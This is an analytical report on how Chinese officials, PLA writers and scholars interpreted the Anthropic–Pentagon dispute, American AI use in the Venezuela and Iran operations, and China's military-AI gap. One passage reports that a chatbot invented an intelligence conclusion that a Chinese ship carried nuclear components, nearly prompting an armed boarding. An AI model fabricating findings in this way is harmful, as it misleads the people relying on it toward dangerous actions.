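The Fudan analysts made the same argument more carefully. They observed that when an army has several suppliers, each has less power to enforce its own rules, so the effective limits come from government contracts, network access rules and operational needs. They also saw drawbacks to both approaches, since company vetoes let firms with no democratic mandate make some security decisions, while a "lawful use" standard alone weakens outside oversight.

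Two other civilian scholars were more interested in safety than in who had won. In the China Daily report *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* (Yang, 2026), Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said that models like Claude were not predictable or robust enough for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, which is close to Anthropic's own position. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University warned that punishing companies for their safeguards teaches the industry to put contracts first.

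### American criticism turned around

American officials have long argued that nobody can fully trust Chinese technology companies, because laws such as the National Intelligence Law can compel them to help the state. Chinese commentators made the same argument about the United States. They asked why anyone should trust American AI if Washington can punish a company for refusing the military access to its model. The researcher Gao Lingyun said that "so-called 'national security'" had become a political tool for making companies serve the government's interests.

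The Atlantic Council accepted that the contradiction was real, since American companies market their independence as an advantage over Chinese ones. But the Chinese commentators tend to leave out differences between the two situations. Anthropic refused in public, sued the government and won one of its two cases. ChinaTalk points out that companies in China must give the government user data on request, and that Chinese observers take domestic surveillance for granted.

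One Guancha column called Anthropic the best possible advertisement for open-source AI. Anthropic had said it could trace suspicious queries to individual researchers at Chinese laboratories, and the columnist took this as proof that a closed model leaves its users exposed. Another Guancha column, 心智观察所, defended the company as consistent, arguing that Amodei both accused Chinese companies and refused the Pentagon because he fears powerful AI in anyone's hands.

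### What the military has said

On March 11, 2026, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, the Chinese defense ministry's spokesman, answered a journalist's question about reports that the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted use of American companies' AI (Xinhua, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026). He said that unrestricted military use, and algorithms with power over life and death, would erode accountability in war and risk a loss of control. He warned that the disaster in the film *The Terminator* could one day come true. He also opposed using an advantage in AI to seek "absolute military hegemony", and the Global Times took its headline from that remark (Wu, *国防部:反对用AI优势谋求绝对军事霸权*, 2026).

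Jiang's office makes his answer an official position, with more authority than any signed essay, but the answer contains little analysis. In the published version, he did not name Anthropic or any other company, or say whether the contracts make American forces stronger. He also described AI as a tool for violating other countries' sovereignty, a reference to Venezuela and Iran. He insisted on human control of weapons, one of the two points on which Anthropic had refused to give way, without crediting the company.

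ChinaTalk's survey may quote a second military author, Zhu Qichao, who published an opinion piece on autonomous weapons in People's Daily in February 2025. The survey describes Zhu as a professor at Peking University, but a scholar of the same name who works on exactly these subjects belongs to the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and is very probably the same person. If so, the survey's only text by a military author is a year older than the dispute and can't be a reaction to it. Zhu asked who is responsible when an AI system makes a bad decision, and noted that people were moving from operating weapons directly to supervising them from outside. Zhu did not discuss American contracts.

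A civilian, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, faced the question most directly connected to Chinese security. In early March, a journalist asked her about reports that the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids and other sensitive networks. In the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), Mao called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace. Her answer treats the companies as possible participants in an attack on China, a more concrete worry than any in the commentary on Anthropic.

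The two surveys sampled civilian media, so officers may have written much more than this, and the PLA may not share TMTPost's opinions.

### A strength to copy or a dependence to exploit

Neither survey reports that any Chinese commentator asked whether the dispute had weakened American forces. PLA analysts would have to consider that question, and they could reasonably reach either of two conclusions.

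Chinese analysts could decide that the Pentagon's link with private companies is a strength and that China should copy it, as it already tries to do with its own civilian firms. The Pentagon bought access to ChatGPT and Gemini, which companies had developed largely for other customers, and reached more than half its workforce in under nine months. When one supplier refused its terms, it found others. American researchers also see these partnerships as an asset. Hvylya's *Anthropic dispute sends a dangerous signal as China races to militarize AI* summarizes a Foreign Affairs article by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, who want Washington to strengthen the partnerships instead of fighting with companies in public.

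The other conclusion is that American forces depend on suppliers that can refuse them. In early March, according to Dawn, Claude was the only model of its class on the Pentagon's classified systems. In Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026), McFaul worried that the Pentagon would lose training and efficiency because it had used Claude longer than the alternatives. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said more cautiously in Axios' *Ban on Anthropic may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (2026) that losing access to the best AI "could undermine" some of the benefits of American combat experience.

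The Pentagon itself made the best case for this second conclusion, that commercial AI is an unreliable foundation for an army. Its lawyers persuaded the appeals court that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that a judge in the majority called this fear reasonable. A PLA author could quote the court to support the same conclusion.

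That argument is weaker now than it was in February. The Pentagon has eight companies on its classified networks, so it no longer relies on one model. One of the eight, Reflection, makes open-source AI, which an army can run on its own machines, where the developer cannot switch it off. Several companies could still withdraw together. Hsieh Pei-shiue, a defense analyst in Taiwan, imagined Anthropic's resistance succeeding, the rest of Silicon Valley following, and China pulling ahead. The letter from Google and OpenAI employees showed that some staff might want their companies to follow Anthropic, but both companies signed with the Pentagon anyway.

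The evidence therefore suggests that the Pentagon's ties to AI companies are an American strength, with a weakness that the Pentagon has reduced but not removed. How much it lost by dropping Claude is still unknown, because the users who could compare Claude with its replacements work on classified networks.

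## What did they conclude from American use of AI in Venezuela and Iran?

American forces used AI in two operations early in 2026. On January 3, special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. On February 28, the United States and Israel began an air and missile campaign against Iran. PLA Daily took the Iran war as proof of AI's value and urged the PLA to move faster. PLA specialists who studied the details gave more credit to spying, jamming and planning than to AI. One detailed essay on Venezuela by a PLA professor does not mention AI.

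### What American forces used

The evidence on Venezuela is thin and comes mainly from a Wall Street Journal report, summarized in Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026). The newspaper reported that the raid involved Claude and that AI helped target several sites in Caracas for bombing. Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation. EurAsian Times' *Oppenheimer Moment! U.S. Deployed Claude AI To "Extract" Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro* (2026) conceded that nobody outside knew how much the planners had relied on the model. The military had access to Claude on its classified networks, through the data company Palantir according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, but that does not show what it did with the model that night.

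The American use of AI in Iran is better documented than in Venezuela. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, confirmed within a week that it was using a range of AI tools. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials named the main one as the Maven Smart System, Palantir's successor to the original Project Maven. The system had included Claude since late 2024, and the order to phase Claude out came only the day before the campaign began.

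| Step of the kill chain | What the software did | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Maven merged radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer |
| Choosing targets | Maven with Claude suggested targets and gave their locations | Press reports |
| Planning the strike | Maven proposed a unit, a direction of attack and munitions | Stanley |
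| Deciding | People made the final decision | Hegseth and Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command |
| Checking the result | Maven with Claude could review damage reports and draw up new target lists | Klare, as a capability of the system |

Stanley was in a position to know, but he was speaking at a Palantir conference and praising a system his own office helps run. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, still cites media reports for the claim that Maven contributed to the pace of the Iran strikes. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit in the first 38 days. Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude suggested "hundreds" of targets. Hundreds would be a small share of 13,000, although the Post's figure may cover only part of the campaign.

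### The PLA Daily commentary of April 23

In a commentary on April 23, 2026, PLA Daily argued mainly that the Iran war was the first in which AI had been part of the entire cycle of operations, from analyzing intelligence and identifying targets to planning and assessment (Liu, 2026, *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*). It said the war had "practically demonstrated and validated" AI's military potential, and that AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point". It called AI a "core engine" that was reshaping warfare, armed forces and the global balance. It concluded that a rapid change in how the PLA uses AI in combat was "inevitable", and necessary if the PLA was to have the advantage in future wars.

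Most of the commentary was about what the PLA should build, and its main concern was situational awareness, meaning a current and accurate picture of the battlefield. The newspaper called for "active early warning" systems that identify targets, track the enemy in real time, issue alerts and predict the enemy's intentions. The next concern was command, where the newspaper said AI could simulate a battle, generate several plans, compare them quantitatively, and offer a "second-level response" (one within seconds) to sudden threats.

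The list continued well beyond targeting:

- algorithms that predict when equipment will need repair or resupply, and unmanned vehicles for the dangerous last stretch to the front;
- munitions that find their own targets despite jamming, and drones that fly in swarms or alongside crewed aircraft, with a "human-in-the-loop";
- defenses against hacking, jamming and disinformation, and "anti-AI" methods for disrupting an opponent's kill chain.

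Only part of this commentary could have come from watching the war in Iran. Klare describes software that helped headquarters choose and plan strikes, not swarms or unmanned supply vehicles. The commentary seems to be a list of capabilities the PLA already wanted, with the war as a new argument for them.

The claim that Iran was a first is more plausible. A summary by the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses also calls the war the first in which AI coordinated the whole kill chain, and *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* (Feldstein 2026) notes that some commentators had labeled it the "first AI war". But this agreement adds little support, because outsiders know about the software largely from American officials and the American press.

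Liu does not name the commentary's author, so it is unclear whether it expresses the newspaper's view or only the writer's. But on April 13, ten days earlier, PLA Daily had published a similar argument by Xu Fangming of the Academy of Military Sciences. Xu wrote that the war had accelerated a shift from "human-led linear killing" to AI-enabled kill webs, in which many sensors and weapons can replace one another.

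### Intelligence before algorithms

Tye Graham, a retired US Army officer, surveyed several articles, including Xu Fangming's, in Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026). The most useful is by Kuang Lasheng, also of the Academy. Kuang argued that the AI systems worked quickly in Iran because the Americans had spent years preparing data for them, through human agents, technical collection, rehearsals and records of people's daily movements. Kuang called this "pre-positioned intelligence preparation" and considered it the foundation of military action, since even a powerful algorithm is of little use if its data is unreliable or out of date.

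If Kuang is right, a military that bought software equal to Maven would still lack most of what made Maven useful, which qualifies the PLA Daily commentary. Theorists at the National University of Defense Technology gave AI a larger role, describing Maven as used across the whole kill web to combine intelligence, rank targets, plan routes, carry out autonomous attacks and team crewed aircraft with drones. China Military Online, the PLA's news site, has also published an article on Maven, *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (roughly, "the US military uses Maven to drive its intelligent transformation").

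PLA work on Venezuela gives AI an even smaller role. In *Characteristics and Reflections of the U.S. Military Invasion of Venezuela*, Xu Shuai, a professor at China's National Defense University, explained the raid as a sequence of precise intelligence, electronic suppression, precision strikes and helicopter landings, without citing AI as a factor. More than 150 aircraft took off from 20 bases. Electronic warfare aircraft and cyberattacks disabled radar, communications and the Caracas power grid. The troops, who had rehearsed on a full-scale copy of Maduro's safe house, seized him within three hours.

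Xu Shuai considered long-term infiltration decisive, since informants had told the CIA where Maduro slept, what he ate and how he traveled. Venezuela's own failures also helped, as many of its troops were on Christmas leave and its Russian missiles, foreign radars and Iranian drones did not work well together. The essay is dated February 25, and the reports about Claude had appeared only that month. Xu may therefore have written too early to consider AI, but the explanation is complete without it.

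Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), engineers in the PLA's Unit 63893, used the same raid as a case study of crewed aircraft working with drones. They were more impressed than Xu Shuai and wrote that the raid "fully demonstrated" what such teams can do. They named AI as one of the technologies that had brought these teams into combat but, like Xu, focused on their own specialty, in their case data links and methods of command.

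Similarly, Graham noticed that PLA scholars mostly found support in the Iran war for ideas they already held. Much of the research on kill webs and AI-assisted targeting predates the war. The scholars may still be right, but because they were looking for confirmation, the war is weaker evidence for their theories than they suggest.

The PLA posted "Five Lessons From U.S.-Israeli Strikes On Iran" on social media. The lessons that The Cipher Brief quotes are about superior firepower, self-reliance, "blind faith in peace" and the "enemy within", not AI.

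### The school and the ship

On the first day of the Iran war, an American missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iran said at least 168 people died, most of them schoolgirls, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). The building had once been part of a military base. According to Klare's account of Central Command's preliminary assessment, American intelligence maps did not show that the building had become a school, and it was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

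That account changed on September 19, when Bloomberg reported that, according to people involved in the investigation, the military had used AI in deciding on the strike. China.com, a Chinese news site, relayed the report. This does not show that AI caused the mistake, since an old map could have misled a human planner just as easily. But the strike closely resembles the failure Kuang described, in which a fast system works from outdated information. Graham's survey mentions no PLA article about the school itself.

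The same day, Global Times' *CNN爆料:美军被AI误导,险些冲上中国船只……* (2026) cited a CNN report that an American analyst had used a chatbot that spring to produce an intelligence report claiming that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. The military sent up aircraft and planned to put armed troops aboard the ship. Shortly before the operation, officers rechecked the intelligence and found that the chatbot had invented the conclusion.

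CNN's sources thought the tool was probably a relabeled commercial model, and CNN noted that American agencies use different models with no common safety standard. Global Times also reported the views of Chinese internet users who thought the Americans were blaming software for their own bad analysis. These users cited the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion and the mistaken bombing of a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory. By the same reasoning, people deserve some of the credit when an AI-assisted strike succeeds.

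### The ministry warns and the newspaper urges speed

Defense ministry spokesman Jiang Bin warned about unrestricted military AI six weeks before the PLA Daily commentary. He was answering a journalist who said that American forces had used AI "extensively" in Venezuela and Iran. Jiang added no information about either operation, so his answer is not Chinese confirmation of the journalist's claim.

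The Chinese and English versions of the ministry's text also differ. In the Chinese version, Jiang said that people must lead the military use of AI (由人主导). The English version adds a firmer commitment that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". Xinhua led its English report with this stronger wording.

Jiang's tone was very different from that of PLA Daily, which described American wartime AI as a success the PLA had to match. But their positions are compatible, since Jiang did not object to military AI in itself, and PLA Daily included a human in the loop when it described teams of crewed and uncrewed systems.

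According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told the United Nations on June 15 that military AI is an "irreversible trend" and that China gives priority to preventing its risks. On October 24, People's Daily Online carried a PLA Daily theory article, *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (roughly, "grasp the timing and momentum of military intelligentization"). It opened with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology changes how armies fight, often against their commanders' will. The articles written for officers are a better guide to what the PLA intends to do than the warnings to foreign governments, which state what China opposes.

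### From Iran to a war with China

Both wars were easier for the United States than a war with China would be. Xu Shuai thought Venezuela's defeat unsurprising because it was so much weaker. American jammers silenced Venezuelan communications while American networks kept working. Iran was stronger, but 1,500 of its air defense targets were hit in 38 days, according to the White House. China has far more aircraft, missiles and air defenses than either country, and could attack American bases, satellites and data links from the first hour of a war. The raid on Caracas did not test whether an American network could still move data and detect false reports under attack, a problem Li and Zheng raised in PLA Daily in 2020.

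AI's effect is also hard to separate from that of other factors. Cooper called the opening of the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 attack on Iraq. The Americans managed about half as much in 2003 without these tools, and they have since improved much besides their software. A March column from Japan's Maritime Self-Defense Force attributed the campaign's pace to surveillance, precision weapons, networked command and drones. GigaLaw's *AI Tools Playing Important Role in U.S., Israeli Attacks on Iran* lists months of planning and a massive assembly of forces ahead of AI.

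The clearest measurement comes from outside the war. According to CSET, an American army corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. This is strong evidence that the software saves labor, but it doesn't show that the targets were better or that hitting them brought victory closer.

Software that finds targets faster can also use up munitions sooner, and in Iran the American supply soon became a limit. *Iran War Has Drained U.S. Supplies of Critical, Costly Weapons* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that by late April the United States had fired about 1,100 stealth cruise missiles built for a war with China, close to the number it had left. It had also used more than 1,000 Tomahawks, roughly ten times what it buys in a year, and more than 1,200 Patriot interceptors, which cost over $4 million each.

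*150 Days of Iran War* (2026), published by RSIS, a Singapore research school, summarizes work by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. The think tank's analysts thought the air campaign had begun well, killing Iran's leaders and destroying key military targets, but had become less effective as Iranian resistance hardened. In a symposium in the think tank's journal, the civilian scholars Liao, Tang and colleagues (2026) went further, declaring that the war had broken America's "military myth". Liao also called the American action unprepared, which is hard to reconcile with the years of intelligence work Kuang describes, unless Liao meant political preparation.

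Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei of the Academy of Military Sciences learned as much from Iran as from the United States. Writing on April 12, they stressed distributed command, backup decision centers, and cheap drones that use up costly interceptors. The Korean institute likewise judged that Iran's dispersed command and drones had offset the American advantage in AI. These assessments are consistent with PLA Daily's if AI improved American targeting but did not decide the war.

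PLA analysts still have reason to take the American experience seriously. Central Command now has records of how its software and staff performed over thousands of real strikes, including the errors. The PLA has not fought a war since 1979, and the researchers Desmarais interviewed for *'AI is the key to global power status'* said that the PLA's AI-assisted weapons have been used in simulations but not in a real conflict.

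## How far behind the United States do they think China is?

Most Chinese defense experts who wrote about military AI in the early 2020s thought the United States was ahead. They rarely tried to measure the gap and mostly listed things the PLA could not yet do well. Many believed AI was China's best chance to overtake the American military.

The fullest account of Chinese military analysts' views is Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which CSET published in June 2024. It covers Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, almost all written before ChatGPT's release, so it describes the PLA of that period rather than the PLA of 2026.

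### The 59 articles

Bresnick searched CNKI, a large Chinese journal database, for titles and abstracts that paired "artificial intelligence" with "weapon", or paired AI terms with nuclear weapons, deterrence or strategic stability. Bresnick then discarded irrelevant results, read 130 articles in full, and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Because the search terms centered on weapons and nuclear strategy, the search could easily have missed an article on supply software.

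PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59 articles, people in the arms industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Of the other 11, eight gave no affiliation, two came from companies without clear defense links, and one came from researchers at a ministry. So only about a third are certainly by PLA writers, although more than three-quarters appeared in journals run by the PLA, the arms industry or other state bodies.

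Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick also counted recommendations as signs of weakness. If an author urged China to build better sensors, Bresnick inferred that its current ones were inadequate. This is a reasonable way to read cautious writers, but engineers everywhere recommend better sensors, so it probably makes some authors seem more pessimistic than they intended.

Several authors cited publicly reported American tests as evidence that the United States was ahead. Researchers at a Tsinghua University laboratory wrote that China's military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with other military powers'. Bresnick thought this was perhaps an overstatement.

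### What each obstacle would do to a working system

To see how the obstacles matter, suppose the PLA wants software that finds an American destroyer in the western Pacific and sends the ship's position to a missile unit.

Sensors have to detect the ship first, because no later software can recover a ship they miss. The authors reported trouble sensing ships at sea and telling warships from civilian vessels in crowded waters, and they worried about decoys and camouflage. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance wrote that Chinese companies made many kinds of sensors, but that these were well below the quality of the best foreign ones. He also asked for a government policy to fund such companies, so he had a reason to stress the problem.

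Authors complained of narrow bandwidth, delays and jamming when sending sensor data, and some said it was often "impossible" to send data from a single platform to a processing center in real time. A destroyer at 30 knots moves more than nine kilometers in ten minutes, so a missile aimed with late data may miss.

At the processing center, computers must combine radar, optical and sonar data. Some authors pointed to a shortage of computing power for this, and a few wanted China to make its own advanced semiconductors. The study contains little else about chips because nearly all the articles appeared before the United States restricted chip exports to China on October 7, 2022.

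The software also needs examples to learn from. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it, so other units could not use it for training. Others said the services had trouble sharing data. China had no recent combat data, and its exercises lacked the intensity of real fighting. A program trained on such exercises might recognize a destroyer in calm conditions but fail when the crew was jamming, maneuvering and hiding. Some authors noted that even data from a real battle would be hard to label because of confusion and enemy deception.

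Common standards would let one service's drone pass a target to another service's launcher. Without them, engineers have to build a separate connection for each pair of systems, and the combined system becomes rigid and fragile. One article described development under "scattered and chaotic conditions".

Testing should tell a commander how often the software is right. The authors thought it impossible to test a weapon in every situation where it might be used, and they complained about high costs and the lack of agreed methods. They also wanted weapons tested both individually and in groups, because a drone that works alone may fail in a swarm. Without good tests, a commander has little reason to trust the software when it labels a ship a destroyer.

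An enemy could also attack the system itself by corrupting its training data, altering its algorithms or breaking into the network. Operators who don't know whether someone has broken in can't fully trust what it shows them. PLA-affiliated authors pointed to a 2011 cyberattack on American drones at Creech Air Force Base as proof that even the most advanced military was vulnerable.

Finally, the system needs trained people to run it and judge its output. The articles raised workforce problems, but Bresnick chose not to analyze them.

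Bresnick thought the problems with network security, communications and trustworthy AI resembled American ones, while those with data, sensors, standards and testing might be especially serious for China. Many of the problems in the second group have little to do with AI itself. Paper records and incompatible equipment are failures of informatization, the stage that should come before intelligentization.

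### What later articles add

Wang and colleagues, who studied articles published from January 2024 to July 2025, found that PLA engineers still complained of having few data sets for underwater environments and too little real data on complex air combat. Many were looking for ways around the shortage, such as smaller models, artificial data, and methods that learn from a few examples. The earlier authors had recommended similar remedies, so the problem had lasted. Because the two studies drew on different journals, they cannot show whether the complaint has become more or less common.

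The newer articles discuss people much more. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argued that the quality of the users determines whether intelligentized operations succeed. A PLA Daily article made the same point with a proverb that what matters with a violin is "the skill of the player". Wang and colleagues connect this concern with the "five incapables", an older PLA phrase for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. The phrase isn't about AI, but an officer who can't judge a situation is unlikely to notice an error in software's assessment of it.

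The PLA has acted on some of these complaints. In April 2024 it created the Information Support Force, which is responsible for its networks, and in June 2025 it announced an engineering university for the force, whose majors include big data. These steps don't prove that the data links would survive jamming.

Data was still a concern in 2026, when Kuang Lasheng of the Academy of Military Sciences attributed the speed of American AI in Iran to years of intelligence preparation.

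### Overtaking on the curve

The hope of passing the United States has a slogan, "overtaking on the curve" (弯道超车), the racing term that Li Minghai used in 2018. In its military use, the curve stands for a change in the form of war.

PLA writers were discussing such a change by 2016. In January, PLA Daily published an essay by Pang Hongliang on the dawn of an intelligentized military revolution. In April, *China Military Science* summarized a workshop on what the AI program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol meant for military command. In October 2017, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, endorsed the slogan, calling intelligentization a "rare opportunity" for the PLA to overtake on the curve.

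*The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, a Taiwanese study (Chai and Hsieh, 2024), gives the clearest version of this reasoning. For decades China copied foreign weapons, and by the time it had mastered one generation, the leading countries could be building the next. Chai and Hsieh see no chance for China to overtake them in mature fields such as mechanical engineering and electronics. But military AI is still new, so China could start on equal terms with the other powers. They cite a 2019 article in the Chinese journal *National Defense* (国防) for this view.

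Lee sets this optimism against gloomier Chinese assessments. A 2018 Chinese paper found that the PLA had too few AI tools to process the data its already extensive surveillance equipment collected. Many Chinese commentators, including Xi, also thought the PLA lacked the organization and personnel for war between whole systems. The official timetable is also slow, with "full modernization" due by 2035 and a "world class military" by 2050.

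The slogan doesn't directly contradict the admissions, because overtaking implies being behind. It is less clear whether AI can make up for the earlier stages of modernization or depends on them. Liu Guozhi said the PLA should build intelligentization on its existing mechanization and informatization, and also use it to improve both. But according to Chai and Hsieh, a 2022 Party study guide said informatization was still incomplete. The faults described in Bresnick's 59 articles suggest that AI works less well when that stage is unfinished, because software cannot learn from records that haven't been digitized.

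That makes a general leap past the United States unlikely, but narrower gains are still possible. Chai and Hsieh expect the PLA to concentrate on particular kinds of operation, or to combine existing equipment in new tactics. PLA authors are sometimes more ambitious. In 2025 Fu Wanjuan hoped that China would open a generational gap over others, which is what Li Minghai had feared in 2018 would happen to China.

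### The gap in models and chips

PLA authors seldom say how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. The closest thing to a ranking is the 2024 National University of Defense Technology study that gave the United States a "relative advantage" in top-level and original research. The models Chinese military researchers use are also some indication. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* concludes that the PLA and the arms industry have very likely adapted foreign and Chinese language models for intelligence work. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC’s Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* describes Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, as a preferred base for military applications.

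Building on Llama suggests respect for American models. It also means China can lag in making models without lagging as far in using them, because anyone can download an open model. The Pentagon's latest annual report to Congress, quoted in DefenseScoop (2025), says that Chinese language models narrowed the performance gap in 2024.

Censorship may handicap China. *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites an analyst named Baughman, who says Party rules put some training data off limits. Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about making AI "politically reliable", so PLA researchers either don't see this as a problem or don't discuss it publicly.

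The early PLA articles contain little about chips beyond calls for domestic production. Chai and Hsieh call the American controls a barrier the PLA will find hard to cross. At one point they predict that without advanced technology, the whole program will be unsustainable and Chinese military power will stagnate or decline.

They conclude, more moderately, that China cannot reverse its lag in the short term but can look for other ways to make advanced chips. They mention a process similar to 7-nanometer production that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC developed without the most advanced Dutch machines, although its yields were low, its costs were high and most of the other equipment it used was American. This moderate view has held up better. In September 2025 the PLA paraded new unmanned forces, and the purchasing requests that Probasco and colleagues studied cover a wide range of AI. In an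 undated commentary for CEPA, an American policy institute, Bresnick wrote that the controls had slowed China's AI ambitions "to some degree".

### The gap in data, experience and skill

PLA authors and foreign researchers agree most closely on data and combat experience. In the Foreign Affairs essay *China's AI Arsenal*, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) credit the United States with "critical advantages" in computing power, technical talent and operational experience. They note that military AI needs data not readily available on the internet, such as classified images of weapons and the electronic signatures of radars, and that the PLA lacks many of these data sets. Chai and Hsieh cite a Pentagon official's statement that American sensors were collecting more than 22 terabytes of intelligence a day in 2017.

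The PLA's main substitute for experience is simulation. PLA writers quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine hope that generative AI can quickly build combat simulations from plain-language descriptions. China also holds a national computer wargaming contest, whose first six editions drew nearly 100,000 entries from hundreds of military and civilian schools. Chai and Hsieh think one aim of the contest is to collect data for training AI, but they doubt the data's value. They say that data from a closed simulation is too "clean" and that amateur players may set up scenarios wrongly. They warn that software trained on such games could be unreliable.

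The shortage of skilled people is mainly a problem inside the military. China produces many engineers, and Chai and Hsieh cite a forecast that by 2025 it would award twice as many doctorates in science and engineering as the United States. But private companies pay better than the PLA. In 2017 the PLA ended a program for recruiting officers from civilian universities because it attracted too few suitable people. Some companies also avoid military work because they fear foreign sanctions.

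The PLA's command structure makes this worse. Software that proposes a strike within seconds saves little time if the unit has to wait for permission from above. Chai and Hsieh argue that the PLA would have to give front-line units much more authority, which goes against its habit of centralized control. *China's AI Arsenal*, by American researchers, warns that Chinese leaders distrust their own chain of command and may be tempted to use AI in place of weak officers. The gap in skill would then be a reason to adopt the software faster, even though weak officers are the least able to supervise it.

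### Drones and production

Outsiders rate China most highly on drones and manufacturing. Wang and colleagues say that China dominates the world drone market and could use civilian drones and self-driving vehicles for military supply work. *China's AI Arsenal* points to Chinese manufacturing and to PLA requests for large numbers of small, cheap drones. It adds that, as the war in Ukraine has shown, success with drones also depends heavily on training operators quickly and not destroying friendly drones by mistake.

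PLA authors are less sure of an advantage. The 2024 survey of American unmanned systems was admiring, and some of the articles Bresnick read complained that China was developing unmanned boats and submersibles without robust standards. In April 2022 a PLA logistics officer claimed on state television only that "we are gradually developing a whole system of unmanned intelligent equipment", according to Lee.

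They do see Chinese strengths elsewhere. Some of the writers Bresnick studied said that Chinese hypersonic missiles could confuse American radars and infrared satellites. Wang and colleagues quote a major general in the Central Theater Command who said the PLA must seize the opportunity of China's "vigorous economic development" to win future wars. He treated the civilian economy as a military asset, much as the American researchers do.

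### Why both sides call themselves behind

While Chinese experts worry about an American lead, some Americans say China is ahead. In October 2021 the Financial Times reported that a former Pentagon software chief believed the United States had already lost the AI contest. In July 2023 Time reported similar warnings from technology leaders.

Part of the explanation is that each side sees its own problems more clearly than the other's. PLA engineers know their own paper records and unreliable data links, but they know American forces largely through published tests and official documents. Americans likewise know their own procurement delays but see Chinese weapons on parade. Before the September 2025 parade, the defense ministry, Xinhua and People's Daily all ran headlines about how intelligentized the equipment was. *China's AI Arsenal* opens with that parade but concedes that Chinese state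 media may oversell such systems.

Chinese and American authors also measure different things. Chinese authors tend to compare what each military can do now, where American experience counts heavily. The American essay in Foreign Affairs accepts that lead but expresses concern about how fast the PLA is experimenting. These two assessments can both be right. In the CEPA commentary, Bresnick wrote that it is impossible to know which country is ahead, and in which applications.

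People in both countries can also benefit from saying their own side is behind. A Chinese engineer can use an American lead to argue for research money, and a reformer can use it against officers who resist change. Lee cites a foreign assessment that much Chinese writing on systems warfare still seems meant to persuade the officer corps to accept its basic requirements. In Washington, fear of China strengthens the case for faster purchasing and closer ties with AI companies, both of which *China's AI Arsenal* recommends. The US government also justified its 2022 chip controls partly by citing Chinese military uses of AI.

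These motives are a reason to trust specific admissions more than general ones, though they do not make either kind false. A statement that Chinese military AI is in its infancy could support almost any request for money. The Dalian authors reported that the military still kept data on paper, a specific, embarrassing claim that their colleagues could have checked.

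## Do they expect AI to give the United States a decisive advantage?

PLA authors often warn that China could fall behind in military AI, but they seldom predict that the United States will gain a lead that cannot be countered. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, the main PLA article to treat AI as possibly decisive, discusses adversaries in general and never names the United States. Two civilian scholars raise the most specific fear, that AI could help American forces find and destroy the missiles China would need to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

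### What Rong and Hu wrote about AGI

Rong and Hu, of China's National Defense University, published their article in January 2025 in a long-running PLA Daily column on intelligentized warfare. Hu, the wargame designer, has also written more than ten monographs, and Hu's audio course on the science of war had over 33 million plays on the PLA's education platform by 2020. Hu's standing gives the article more weight than most signed essays.

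Rong and Hu reject the view, which they attribute to "many" people, that large models are only "enabling" technologies (赋能). People who hold this view think AI makes existing weapons smarter and more efficient but can't bring about a military revolution. They cite cyber weapons as a precedent, and Rong and Hu agree that many countries' high hopes for these weapons now look somewhat exaggerated. The article's translator points out that "enabling" is also the standard word in Chinese digital economy policy, so in rejecting it Rong and Hu were departing from the government's usual way of talking about AI.

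They think AGI is different because it would react much faster than people and know far more. More important to them, it would speed up science and technology in general. If that is right, a country ahead in AGI could soon be ahead in many other weapons too. They also expect AGI to produce fast swarms of autonomous weapons that are strong in attack and hard to stop. They expect AGI itself to keep changing because each development cycle is short.

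To show that the technology does more than enable, they list current military uses of AI such as intelligence analysis, training and logistics, but software that speeds up supply work is a good example of enabling. They also call large language models a "representative form" of AGI, although the editor's introduction defines AGI as human-level intelligence. It is often unclear whether they mean the software of 2025 or a future machine.

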